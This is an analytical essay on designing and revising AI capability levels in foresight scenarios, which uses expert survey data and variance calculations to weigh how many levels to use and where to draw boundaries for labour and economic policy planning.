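# Choosing and Revising Capability Levels in AI Foresight

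## What capability levels in AI foresight are and what they are used for

Foresight exercises on artificial intelligence (AI) describe several possible futures so that governments, firms and researchers can test their plans against each. Many exercises sort these futures by what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, usually 2030, using ordered categories called capability levels, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress. A labour ministry could use these levels when deciding whether to pay for retraining. If AI in 2030 handles routine digital work and leaves judgement to people, the ministry can move displaced clerks into jobs supervising the new systems. If AI can do most desk work, there may be too few such jobs, and the ministry also has to consider income support or taxation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) draws a similar contrast from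 earlier research, but in terms of how fast AI spreads. Slow and uneven diffusion favours targeted help for workers, while rapid and broad automation may call for tax and redistribution reforms without peacetime precedent. The ministry can choose which futures to plan for without knowing which one it will face, but someone has to define the boundaries between them.

A scenario describes one possible future. It often combines a capability level with assumptions about other matters, such as who owns the leading systems or how far governments cooperate. A boundary is the criterion that separates one capability level from the next, such as the ability to finish work that would take a skilled person a month. Granularity is how finely the levels divide the range of possible capability. It depends on the spacing of the levels as well as their number, because three levels bunched close to today's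 technology leave the far end of the range undivided.

### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A forecast attaches a number to an outcome, such as a 14% chance of an event or growth of 2.5% a year, so anyone can score it afterwards. Scenarios usually do not. The UK Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), and it expects the real future to mix elements of several. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) also decline to put probabilities on their four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

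The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) presents three projections for the next 36 months as preparation rather than prediction, but it also gives them probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%. Those probabilities make the projections forecast categories, however the report labels them, and readers may fairly expect the precision of a forecast.

A conditional forecast combines the two forms. The forecaster assumes that AI has reached a given level and predicts an outcome from there. Karger and colleagues collected such forecasts from economists, AI specialists, members of the public and people with a record of accurate prediction. All participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated US economic growth, employment and inequality under each.

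### Capability, adoption and impact

Capability is what a system can do. Adoption is how widely people use that capability, and impact is what follows for jobs, incomes or safety. A program that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist already has the capability, but hospitals may not use it for years because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes. If they adopt it, they may employ fewer radiologists, or have the same number read more scans.

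Levels that mix capability with use are hard to work with, because a reader who disagrees with a label cannot tell which part is wrong. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the three levels described capability only, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. They also counted an ability as achieved only if an AI system could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today, which ties capability a little more closely to the workplace. A system that drafts contracts well but costs ten times a paralegal's wage would fail this test, while one that drafts them well and cheaply would pass even if no law firm bought it.

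The Government Office for Science's earlier scenarios, from 2023, treated job losses as part of adoption. After criticism from peer reviewers, it made labour displacement a separate factor so that users would not confuse how widely firms use AI with how that use affects employment. It also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume higher capability will bring higher adoption, which may not happen if access is restricted or if legal and cultural barriers persist. The appliedAI Institute's projections differ only in the speed of technical progress and treat adoption as a consequence of it. This keeps other factors out of the definition of the levels, but it leaves the ministry without a scenario in which AI is very capable and few employers use it.

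Two of the British scenarios show that outcomes for workers can differ widely at the same capability level. On a scale from 1 to 5, *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* both score 3 for capability, and their descriptions of the technology are almost identical. In both, AI systems match an average person at most cognitive tasks, can automate most of what a remote worker does, and complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In *Augmented Growth*, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In *Transformation Economy*, most firms automate many of the roles that people can perform remotely, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new work. Labour displacement scores 2 in *Augmented Growth* and 4 in *Transformation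 Economy*, although their adoption scores differ by only one point. The ministry's retraining scheme would also need different courses, because new jobs in *Augmented Growth* are largely in integrating and overseeing AI, whereas those in *Transformation Economy* centre on manual skill, physical presence and human contact.

The scenario writers constructed this pair, so it shows only that such divergence is conceivable. Survey evidence suggests that experts also find it likely. When Karger and colleagues broke down their experts' disagreement about the long-run economy, most of it came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would advance. Forecasts for labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, show the same pattern. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift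 growth, but not transform it*, the economists' median forecasts for 2050 were 59.2% after slow progress, 57.0% after moderate progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. Under rapid progress alone, the 10th to 90th percentile range was 45.5% to 61.0%. That range is more than three times as wide as the gap between the slow and rapid medians, and it includes the slow median, so knowing the capability level would reduce the ministry's uncertainty but leave much of it in place.

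### Testing a policy

The Government Office for Science recommends testing a proposed policy against all five of its scenarios. Officials ask what in each scenario would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. For this use, a boundary between capability levels should fall where a decision would change. The levels can be somewhat vague and may overlap, since nobody has to classify the real world with them. But they need to extend far enough beyond today's capabilities to strain the policy.

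The appliedAI Institute lists 33 measures for European governments and marks each by the projections of AI progress that would justify it. It judges 20 worth taking under any projection, including a platform for reskilling workers. Another eight make sense only if progress at least keeps its recent pace. The remaining five, which include contingency plans for severe and rapid job loss, make sense only if progress accelerates. The boundary between continued and accelerated progress therefore matters to an official drawing up emergency plans but not to one building the reskilling platform. These are the institute's own judgements, and another group might sort the measures differently, but sorting them this way quickly shows whether a boundary between levels affects any decision.

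A user may also drop levels. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only the three scenarios that share this assumption: *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The department reasoned that its main question was how the health system would deploy, govern and capture value from advanced AI. The boundary between slowed and continued progress did not matter for that question. But without the slower scenarios, the department does not test its plans against a decade in which AI progress falls short of expectations.

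### Eliciting conditional forecasts

Boundaries matter more when a study asks experts to spread their probability across the levels. The levels must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible future, so that whatever happens fits exactly one level, even if only roughly. Scenarios that could occur in combination, like the British ones, need further work before experts can assign them probabilities this way.

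With a proper division, the conditional forecasts can be put back together. Let *Y* be an outcome and *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ the levels. Then the overall expectation is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each level:

E(*Y*) = P(*L*₁) · E(*Y* | *L*₁) + P(*L*₂) · E(*Y* | *L*₂) + P(*L*₃) · E(*Y* | *L*₃)

The economists' answers allow a rough check of whether their forecasts for each level fit their overall forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that they gave moderate progress a 47% chance and rapid progress 14%, which leaves about 39% for slow progress. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports their median forecasts for annual growth in 2050 as 2.0% under slow progress, 2.8% under moderate and 3.5% under rapid. The weighted average is 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.8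 + 0.14 × 3.5, or about 2.6%. When asked for a forecast without supposing any level, the economists said 2.5%. The match is only suggestive, because medians do not have to average out as expectations do, but a large gap would have been a warning that respondents were not treating the levels as parts of one whole.

The definition of a level must also leave out what the experts are asked to forecast. If the rapid level had included mass unemployment, the ministry would have learned nothing from a forecast of employment under rapid progress. It did not, so the economists' answers are usable. They predicted that a retraining programme would raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point under rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute puts at roughly 2.76 million additional people in the labour force. Such a figure is reliable only to the extent that respondents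 understand "rapid" in the same way. If one economist pictures excellent software and another pictures robots in every factory, the median of their answers is not a sound forecast for either scenario.

### Tracking which future is arriving

The same levels can also be used to track how AI is developing. The Government Office for Science suggests that officials ask how they would know they were moving towards one future or another, and what they would have to measure. The appliedAI Institute runs such a monitor, in which AI-based tools collect news and signals and human experts review the assessments.

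A boundary used for tracking has to be observable early enough to act on. Karger and colleagues come close to this by using freelance software jobs. At their slow level, AI handles half of the jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and at the moderate level, almost all of those that would take five days. An evaluator could in principle sample such jobs and count how many AI completes. The appliedAI Institute separates its lower two projections by whether capabilities improve "only marginally" or at roughly the pace of recent years. This is clear enough for a workshop, but tracking it would require an agreed measure of pace. The word "today" in a definition is also a problem, because its meaning changes each time the publisher updates the page.

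Existing measures each cover only part of a capability level. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that leading AI systems complete about half the time. By February 2026, that length had risen from a few minutes to about 12 hours. The METR trend seems a natural measure for the British and OECD descriptions, since both use month-long tasks to mark continued progress. However, the Government Office for Science warns against relying on it too heavily because the tasks are structured and easy to check, success half the time is far from dependable, and progress on messier work may not follow the same trend.

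### Levels in current use

The table below also includes three other exercises. Threshold 2030 was a conference of economists, policy experts and forecasters in Boston. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), divides capability growth in two and combines it with a second variable, the concentration of AI development, to produce five scenarios.

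| Exercise | Publisher | Date | Levels | Labels, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2030 | Convergence Analysis and Metaculus | October 2024 (conference) | 3 | Improved current systems; powerful narrow systems; powerful general systems |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Forecasting Research Institute (Murphy and colleagues) | November 2025 | 3 | Slow; moderate; rapid |
| AI trajectories through 2030 | OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | February 2026 | 4 | Progress stalls; slows; continues; accelerates |
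| AI Scenarios 2030 | UK Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 3 | Slowed; continued; taken off |
| The future of AI | CFG | Undated | 2 | Gradual; fast |
| Preparing for the Age of AI | appliedAI Institute | August 2026 (latest update) | 3 | Plateau; continued pace; accelerated pace |

Sets of capability levels can use similar labels for different levels. In the lowest OECD level, capabilities are largely unchanged in 2030, while even in the lowest British level, systems are substantially more capable than those of 2026. A ministry would have to compare the descriptions before applying forecasts made for one set to another.

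### Too coarse or too fine

A set of levels can be so coarse that futures calling for different responses share a label. Suppose the labour ministry used only two levels, progress slower than today's and progress at least as fast. The upper level would include both AI that does a month's work under human direction and AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, and a plan suited to the first could fail under the second. But futures within a level can also differ in ways that finer levels would not capture. *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* have the same capability score but different institutions and labour markets, so the ministry would need a second variable to distinguish them.

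A set can also be too fine, so that experts cannot tell neighbouring levels apart. Two panellists who expect the same technology may then choose different levels, and their forecasts may differ only because they read the wording differently. The Government Office for Science has a five-point scale for capability but places its scenarios only at points 1, 3 and 5, which leaves a gap between each level and the next. A set can be both too fine and too coarse, for example when three levels make fine distinctions between modest improvements and a fourth covers everything beyond them.

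## How many levels a foresight exercise should distinguish

Recent AI foresight exercises mostly use three capability levels, although CFG uses two and the OECD four. Each extra level divides the range of possible futures more finely, but it also gives experts another description to read, another set of forecasts to make and another boundary to interpret. Three is a reasonable starting point for most exercises, and a fourth helps when three would leave out a future that matters to the user. Beyond four, adding a second variable such as adoption is usually more informative for a planner than adding another capability level.

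### What an extra level adds

A simple model shows how quickly the gain from adding levels shrinks. Suppose capability in 2030 is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and an exercise divides the scale into *k* levels of equal width. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 1/12 over the whole scale and 1/(12*k*²) within a single level, so learning the level removes 1 − 1/*k*² of the variance. Going from two levels to three removes another 14 percentage points, but going from four to five removes only about two. Meanwhile, the work grows steadily, as the last two columns of the table show.

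| Levels | Variance removed in the model | Has a middle level | Scenarios after adding two yes-or-no variables | Median forecasts for 15 outcomes at two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | No | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 89% | Yes | 12 | 90 |
| 4 | 94% | No | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 96% | Yes | 20 | 150 |

The percentages are only a guide, because real capability has more than one dimension and some futures are more likely than others. They also describe uncertainty about capability, not about growth or jobs.

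The last column uses 15 outcomes because Karger and colleagues covered about that many at each of their three levels. Their survey took eight hours on average, and they paid experts $100 an hour. To save effort, they asked for only a median under slow progress and under moderate progress. For some outcomes, they also collected a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, but only under rapid progress and for the overall forecast. As a result, they could not measure the spread of opinion under slow and moderate progress separately, so they had to treat the two as one level in part of their analysis. A fourth level would have added about 30 more medians.

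Many respondents also had trouble making their answers fit together. For some, the overall forecast was too narrow to be an average of the forecasts for each level. Karger and colleagues dropped 8% of the economists' answers and 42% of the general public's from their analysis of labour force participation in 2050 for this reason. Some of these mismatches may come from the curves the researchers fitted rather than from respondents' confusion. But the gap between the two groups suggests that an exercise for non-specialists should use few levels.

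### Two levels

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) distinguishes only two levels of AI progress, exponential and incremental, which is the fewest possible. It combines these with whether the workforce is widely ready for AI. If progress is exponential and workers are ready, many occupations disappear but new ones grow quickly, including some that involve directing groups of AI agents. If workers are not ready, firms displace them faster than training systems can respond, and unemployment spikes. Incremental progress leads to teams of people and AI if workers have the skills, and to patchy productivity growth if they do not.

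Four futures are few enough for a company board to discuss in an afternoon, and the design covers the workforce as fully as the technology. But it has only one boundary between levels of AI progress, which is too few to capture every difference that matters. A firm may expect agents that can run a month-long project but still need a person to check the result. This is more than the gradual progress in the Forum's incremental futures, but less than its most optimistic exponential future, in which the timeline to artificial general intelligence has shortened drastically and workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees".

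The Forum also writes economic results into its scenarios. For example, the future with exponential progress and a ready workforce includes global growth close to double digits, so it cannot be used for conditional forecasts of growth. The Forum's nine recommended strategies, such as investing in data governance, are meant to help in all four futures, so a firm that wanted only these strategies would not need capability levels.

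Two levels work best when the user faces one decision with one threshold. If a ministry only has to decide whether to draw up an emergency plan for mass unemployment, it can place the boundary where the plan would become necessary and ignore finer differences.

### Three levels and the pull of the middle

With three levels, an exercise can describe a central expectation and a departure on either side of it. However, an unsure expert may choose the middle level because it seems safe, and a reader may mistake it for the official forecast.

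The survey by Karger and colleagues shows how hard it is to measure how much people favor the middle of three levels because of its position. Economists put 47% on moderate progress, more than on either of the other levels, and AI experts put 46% on it. But superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, put 45% on slow progress and 42% on moderate progress, and the general public gave the two almost equal weight. If the middle position itself strongly attracted people, we would expect to see the effect in all four groups.

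The wording of the question could have raised the figures for moderate progress in two ways. Respondents had to predict which level a panel of experts would choose most often at the end of 2030. Anyone who thought the panel would tend to choose the middle level had a reason to favour moderate progress, whatever they expected of AI. The question also included results from an earlier survey, in which 361 experts had on average expected 48% of panellists to choose moderate progress. The economists' average came within a percentage point of that number. They may have agreed with the earlier experts or stayed close to the number they were shown. A designer could test for these effects by withholding the earlier results from half of the respondents, or by giving half of them a version with four levels.

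### Four levels and the climate precedent

The best-known precedent for using an even number of levels is climate research, which used four representative concentration pathways to describe how greenhouse gases might build up. Their labels, 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5, give the approximate extra heating of the Earth in 2100 in watts per square metre. The usual explanation for the even number is that people tend to treat the middle of an odd set as the best estimate.

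Many studies still treated the highest pathway as the default, or "business as usual", although it was one of four and not a forecast. The OECD's four AI levels carry a similar risk, because "progress continues" sounds more like a default than "progress stalls" or "progress accelerates". Removing the middle level therefore helps little if the name of another level makes it sound normal.

The climate precedent is also limited because extra heating is a physical quantity and AI capability has no comparable unit. Climate researchers could measure how far apart the pathways were and check whether they covered the published range. Without such a unit, four AI levels may look evenly spaced on the page when two of them describe nearly the same technology.

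A better reason to add a fourth level is to cover outcomes that the other three leave out. The OECD added its extra level at the bottom, to cover a stall in progress. Other exercises may need one at the top. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their rapid level may not represent the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. They also point out that two people who understand the level in the same way can still picture different worlds, because one expects AI to barely pass the boundary and the other expects it to go far beyond. A level above rapid would separate these two people, but another level between slow and moderate would not.

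### Five levels and the growth in combinations

Five levels can cover a stall, three ordinary futures and an extreme advance. But they also bring back a middle level, and they leave experts less probability to assign to each level. A quarter of the economists in the survey gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less. If the researchers had split that level in two, these economists would have had to forecast growth and employment in scenarios they considered only a few per cent likely.

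Small panels have a further reason to prefer coarse categories. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rates how useful various government responses would be in an AI crisis. It uses three-point scales because, with so few raters, a reliable ordering was preferable to a finer but noisier one. Coarser capability levels are likewise preferable when experts cannot reliably tell finer ones apart, which agreement statistics from a pilot can reveal.

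Adding other variables multiplies the levels. Mengesha and colleagues consider four classes of threat, including loss of control over AI and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class they use three variables with two settings each, such as intended or unintended harm, which gives eight combinations per class and 32 in all. With three settings per variable, there would be 27 combinations per class and 108 in all. They had 65 government responses to rate against the scenarios but time to rate only 13, each at most twice. The Government Office for Science also started from 32 combinations and kept five scenarios.

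A longer list of scenarios does not guarantee wider coverage. Mengesha and colleagues cite 15 planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities also leaned towards terrorism. An exercise with 15 AI futures could have the same fault if most of them describe small variations on current progress.

### What coarse categories cost forecasters

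The arguments so far favour few levels. The strongest evidence for more levels comes from research on probability estimates. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and coarsened the numerical probabilities to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The coarsened forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

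Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories discard information from the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events.

A common scoring rule, the Brier score, makes the cost easy to see. It takes the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

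*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong number. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 2% chance but has to use a category that stands for 10%. The penalty is 0.08², or 0.0064, which makes the expected score about a third worse. An error of the same size near 50% would make it less than 3% worse.

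This evidence applies only in part to scenario levels. The tournament forecasters gave exact numbers, which the researchers then made less precise. An expert who places AI in the moderate level may not have a more precise judgement than that, so asking for finer distinctions could add noise instead of information. Capability levels also combine research, coding, creative work and robotics, whereas probabilities lie on a single scale. Finally, researchers could score the tournament forecasts against the results of many questions, but a 2030 scenario exercise will have only one outcome to check, and experts may still disagree then about which level AI has reached.

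Experts can also give precise probabilities for a small number of levels. Economists in the main survey gave rapid progress a median probability of 10%. Economists on the Forecasting Research Institute's longitudinal panel, who answered a shorter version in February and March 2026, gave it 20%. Calling rapid progress "unlikely" in both cases would hide that the second figure is twice the first. The tournament evidence therefore supports asking experts for percentages more than it supports adding a fourth level.

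### A test for each boundary

A boundary earns its place if it separates outcomes or decisions. For outcomes, a standard identity makes the test exact. With *Y* as the outcome and *L* as the capability level,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *L*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *L*])

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone learns the level. The second is the between-level variance, which measures how much the expected outcome differs between levels. If expected growth were the same at every level, the second term would be zero and knowing the level would not help predict average growth.

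Merging two neighbouring levels can only reduce the between-level variance. If the levels have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and expected outcomes *m*₁ and *m*₂, the loss is

*p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂) · (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²

A boundary therefore matters most when the levels on either side of it are both fairly likely and lead to very different outcomes. The formula squares the difference in outcomes, so doubling that difference makes the boundary four times as valuable. A boundary between two very different descriptions of AI can still matter little if experts expect the same growth from both.

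Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in their pilot. The government responses a crisis required varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. They concluded that the variables inside each class, rather than the class labels, should guide planning. With so few ratings this is only a hint, but it shows how a familiar division can be of little use for planning.

### Forecasts at three levels

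We can apply the test to a real set of levels using the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, and their final sample contained 69 economists and 52 AI experts, the latter from AI companies and policy research organisations. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the general public. The economists in the sample were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region. The researchers had hoped to include more well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but the sample contained only two.

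For 2030, the economists' median forecasts of annual US growth were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Their forecasts of labour force participation were 61.5%, 60.7% and 59.3%. The gaps between levels are larger for 2050. The table below gives each group's average probabilities and its median growth forecasts for 2050, in the order slow, moderate and rapid. The last two columns are calculated from these figures using the merging formula.

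| Group | Probability of each level (%) | Growth in 2050 (% a year) | Between-level variance left after merging slow and moderate | Left after merging moderate and rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39, 47, 14 | 2.0, 2.8, 3.5 | 50% | 81% |
| AI experts | 38, 46, 16 | 2.6, 4.0, 5.3 | 55% | 78% |
| Superforecasters | 45, 42, 13 | 2.2, 2.6, 4.0 | 89% | 40% |
| General public | 41, 41, 18 | 2.2, 3.0, 4.5 | 80% | 58% |

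For the economists, the average growth forecast across the three levels is 2.586%. The between-level variance is

0.39 × (2.0 − 2.586)² + 0.47 × (2.8 − 2.586)² + 0.14 × (3.5 − 2.586)² ≈ 0.272

Merging slow with moderate reduces this to 0.136, about 50% of its original value, while merging moderate with rapid reduces it only to 0.220, about 81%. An exercise limited to two levels and focused only on average growth should therefore keep the boundary between slow and moderate. The step from moderate to rapid is almost as large as the step from slow to moderate (0.7 points against 0.8), but it contributes less because economists consider rapid progress improbable.

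The economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 also support merging moderate with rapid, which keeps 80% of the between-level variance. Merging slow with moderate keeps 51%. The economists on the longitudinal panel considered rapid progress more likely, but they also forecast a smaller step in growth between moderate and rapid. When their median probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, merging moderate with rapid keeps 80% of the between-level variance in growth, and merging slow with moderate keeps 49%.

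The superforecasters' answers suggest the opposite. They expected growth to differ little between slow and moderate progress but to be much higher under rapid progress, so most of the difference falls at the upper boundary. The general public's growth forecasts also support the upper boundary more than the lower one. The public's median forecast for participation in 2050 was 60% under both slow and moderate progress, so the lower boundary made no difference to it. The superforecasters' result comes from only 35 people, and a slightly higher forecast for moderate progress would weaken it. Still, a designer should run the test separately for each group whose forecasts the exercise will use, and keep both boundaries if the groups disagree.

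These calculations use medians, but the formula requires expected values, and the difference can be large. Karger and colleagues fitted full probability distributions to the economists' answers and compared rapid progress with the other two levels combined. For growth in 2050, their results imply a between-level variance of about 0.25, nearly twice the 0.136 that the medians give for the same split, probably because a few very high growth forecasts raise the average under rapid progress but not the median. The upper boundary may therefore matter more to the economists' forecasts than the table suggests.

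### How much the levels leave unexplained

The difference between rapid progress and the other two levels accounts for only 5.3% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2050, and 3.7% of the variance in their participation forecasts. Separating slow from moderate progress would explain more, perhaps raising the share for growth to about 8%, but more than nine-tenths of the variance in growth forecasts would still be within levels.

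Part of this remainder may reflect differences in capability within a level, which finer levels could separate. But the economists' written explanations mainly cited an ageing population, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and how slowly earlier technologies such as electricity spread through the economy. A fourth or fifth capability level would not account for these factors, but a second variable, such as the speed of adoption, could account for some of them. This is a reason to prefer the World Economic Forum's use of two variables, even if its two capability levels are too coarse.

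Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in disagreement among experts, which was mostly about what happens at a given capability level rather than which level will arrive. In the economists' growth forecasts for 2050, the first kind of disagreement accounted for 19.4% of the total variance and the second for 0.3%. For participation, the figures were 39.7% and 0.2%. Most of the remaining variance came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had instead traced disagreement mainly to different views on the pace of AI.

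The method favours this result to some extent. By treating slow and moderate progress as one level, the researchers left out the boundary on which economists differed most. The middle half of the economists' probabilities ranged from 6.7% to 20% for rapid progress, but from 16.8% to 60% for slow progress. Disagreement about slow versus moderate progress therefore counts as disagreement within a level.

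A rough calculation suggests that the main finding still holds. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate progress, the full width of that range, would raise expected growth in 2050 by about 0.35 points. Under moderate progress alone, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ran from 2.2% to 3.3%, a gap of 1.1 points, so economists who agreed completely on the pace of AI would still differ considerably about growth.

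### Extremes and decisions

The variance test uses only average outcomes, so it can undervalue a level that is improbable but dangerous. Rapid progress changes the expected future and also makes it harder to predict. In the economists' combined forecasts for growth in 2050, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 2.7 percentage points under rapid progress and 2.0 under the other two levels together. For labor force participation, it was 8.2 points under rapid progress and 6.4 under the other two. The combined forecasts gave about a 14% chance that, under rapid progress, fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. The share today is about 62%.

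A planner concerned with such extremes may need a separate level for rapid progress, even if merging it with moderate progress would barely change the estimate of average growth. Suppose that a ministry can prepare an emergency income scheme for €1 billion, and that the scheme would save €20 billion under rapid progress and nothing otherwise. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the expected saving is €2.8 billion, which exceeds the cost, so the scheme is worth preparing. If the ministry merged the two upper levels and described the merged level as moderate progress because that is the likelier of the two, officials would test the scheme against moderate progress and conclude that it saves nothing.

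Outcomes can also differ between two levels without changing a decision. The economists still expected the retraining programme to raise participation when they did not assume rapid progress, but only half as much, so the level matters more for how large to make the programme than for whether to start it. They expected a universal basic income to lower participation by about two points whether or not they assumed rapid progress.

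The survey by Karger and colleagues shows where experts expect outcomes to differ between levels. The researchers also asked respondents which policies they supported, but not whether their support would change with the level. The appliedAI Institute sorted policy measures by projection, which gives some idea of what those answers might look like. An exercise meant to guide policy should ask for both forecasts and preferred policies at each level. If neither changes from one level to the next, the designer can merge the two levels and use the time saved for a second variable.

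## What separates a substantial advance from a transformative one

A designer can use the variance test to decide whether a boundary is worth keeping, but not where to draw it. The top boundary, which separates substantial advances from transformative ones, is usually the hardest to place. In a substantial advance, AI systems do much more than today's, while people still direct the work and fit the pieces together. A transformative advance differs in kind as well as degree.

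Writers on AI disagree about what makes a transformative advance different in kind from a substantial one. Some count the tasks AI can do, some ask whether it still needs direction, some measure the speed of AI research, and some look at how society changes. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, so changing the criterion can move a scenario up or down a level even if its technology stays the same.

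### The share and kind of tasks

The Threshold 2030 conference of October 2024 gave its 30 participants three capability levels, defined mainly by tasks (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025, *Conference Report*). At the first level, the systems of 2030 are more powerful versions of the large language models of 2024, with similar limits. They mostly respond to human direction and do not take the initiative. At the second, they "outperform humans on 95% of well-scoped tasks", but they do worse at combining tasks, handling varied responsibilities and communicating with people, and they still need oversight. At the third, they outperform humans "on all forms of cognitive labor" and could replace people in nearly all jobs.

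The step from 95% to "all" is larger than it sounds because the 95% covers only well-scoped tasks, those whose goal and limits someone has already settled. The description does not specify what share of the economy's work is well scoped. If the share is 40%, second-level AI beats people at 38% of all work, and if it is 80%, at 76%. Two participants could therefore accept the same description while one pictures AI beating people at twice as much work as the other does.

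Even if AI does a high share of tasks better than people, most long projects can still involve people. Suppose a project consists of 20 tasks, and AI has an independent 95% chance of being better than people at each. The chance that AI is better at all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a project of 50 tasks, it is about 8%. This assumes that the remaining tasks are spread evenly. If they cluster in a few occupations, such as negotiation, many other projects would need no people.

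Participants described the economic and social consequences of each level. For the first, they described modest unemployment, lower pay in creative industries and otherwise small wage changes. For the third, the most extreme consequences they described included 40% unemployment, emergency use of a universal basic income and the near-complete displacement of people from cognitive work. Some expected AI systems to draft most political agendas, with people deciding only critical matters. Cheng and colleagues give no comparable figure for the second level, so their summary supports calling the third level transformative but is not enough to classify the second.

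The participants' own forecasts for 2030 were much more conservative. They predicted 6% more physicians, 9% fewer programmers and a stable share of global income going to labour. Their median forecast for global unemployment was 6.39%, according to *Threshold 2030 AI's Economic Reckoning*, a lecturer's account of the full conference report.

These forecasts do not contradict the essays, because participants based them on their own expectations of AI, not on an assigned level. Someone who gives the third level a 4% chance, and expects 40% unemployment at that level and 5% otherwise, should forecast 6.4% (0.04 × 40 + 0.96 × 5). But someone who thinks the third level is likely could forecast the same number if they expect slow adoption. Cheng and colleagues favour the second explanation, because participants expected practical obstacles to limit the spread of AI through 2030 even if capabilities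 advanced rapidly. Asking participants for a forecast at each level would have shown how much each explanation contributed.

The Threshold levels also seem to lack a step between the first and the second. A system that beats people at half of well-scoped tasks, or that works alone for a day and then needs correcting, exceeds the first level but falls well short of the second. Such systems existed by 2026. The Government Office for Science judges that current systems already operate with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains. Karger and colleagues used slow and moderate levels that divide roughly this range, from doing half of one-day freelance software jobs to doing almost all five-day ones. An intermediate level could describe AI that works over several days and does most well-scoped tasks as well as a skilled worker, but makes enough errors that someone has to check each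 result.

The gap between a substantial advance and a transformative one matters to a labour ministry because economic effects may grow quickly between the two. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. They calculate the share of all work done with AI by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of the time people use it for those tasks.

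| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks within AI's reach | Use on those tasks | Work done with AI | Of that, done without a worker | Gain in GDP over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 75% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 90% | 32% |

If slightly more than half of all work is well scoped, AI at Threshold's second level could do about 50% of tasks, the same share as in the extreme scenario. If adoption also matched that scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed. The ministry could reasonably call that transformative, although the conference reserved its strongest description for the next level up.

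Counting the tasks an AI system can do works well for this kind of question because employers hire people to do tasks, and an evaluator can sample them. It fails when a system can do very few tasks but one of them matters enormously. An AI program that could only design a cheap fusion reactor would score very low on a count of tasks, but it could change the world's energy supply.

### Independence from human direction

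The criterion of independence distinguishes between AI systems that do the same tasks with different amounts of human supervision. Suppose a company uses AI for the same tasks in two years. In the first year, a manager assigns each task and checks the result. In the second, the system plans the work and finishes it alone, so the company needs fewer people.

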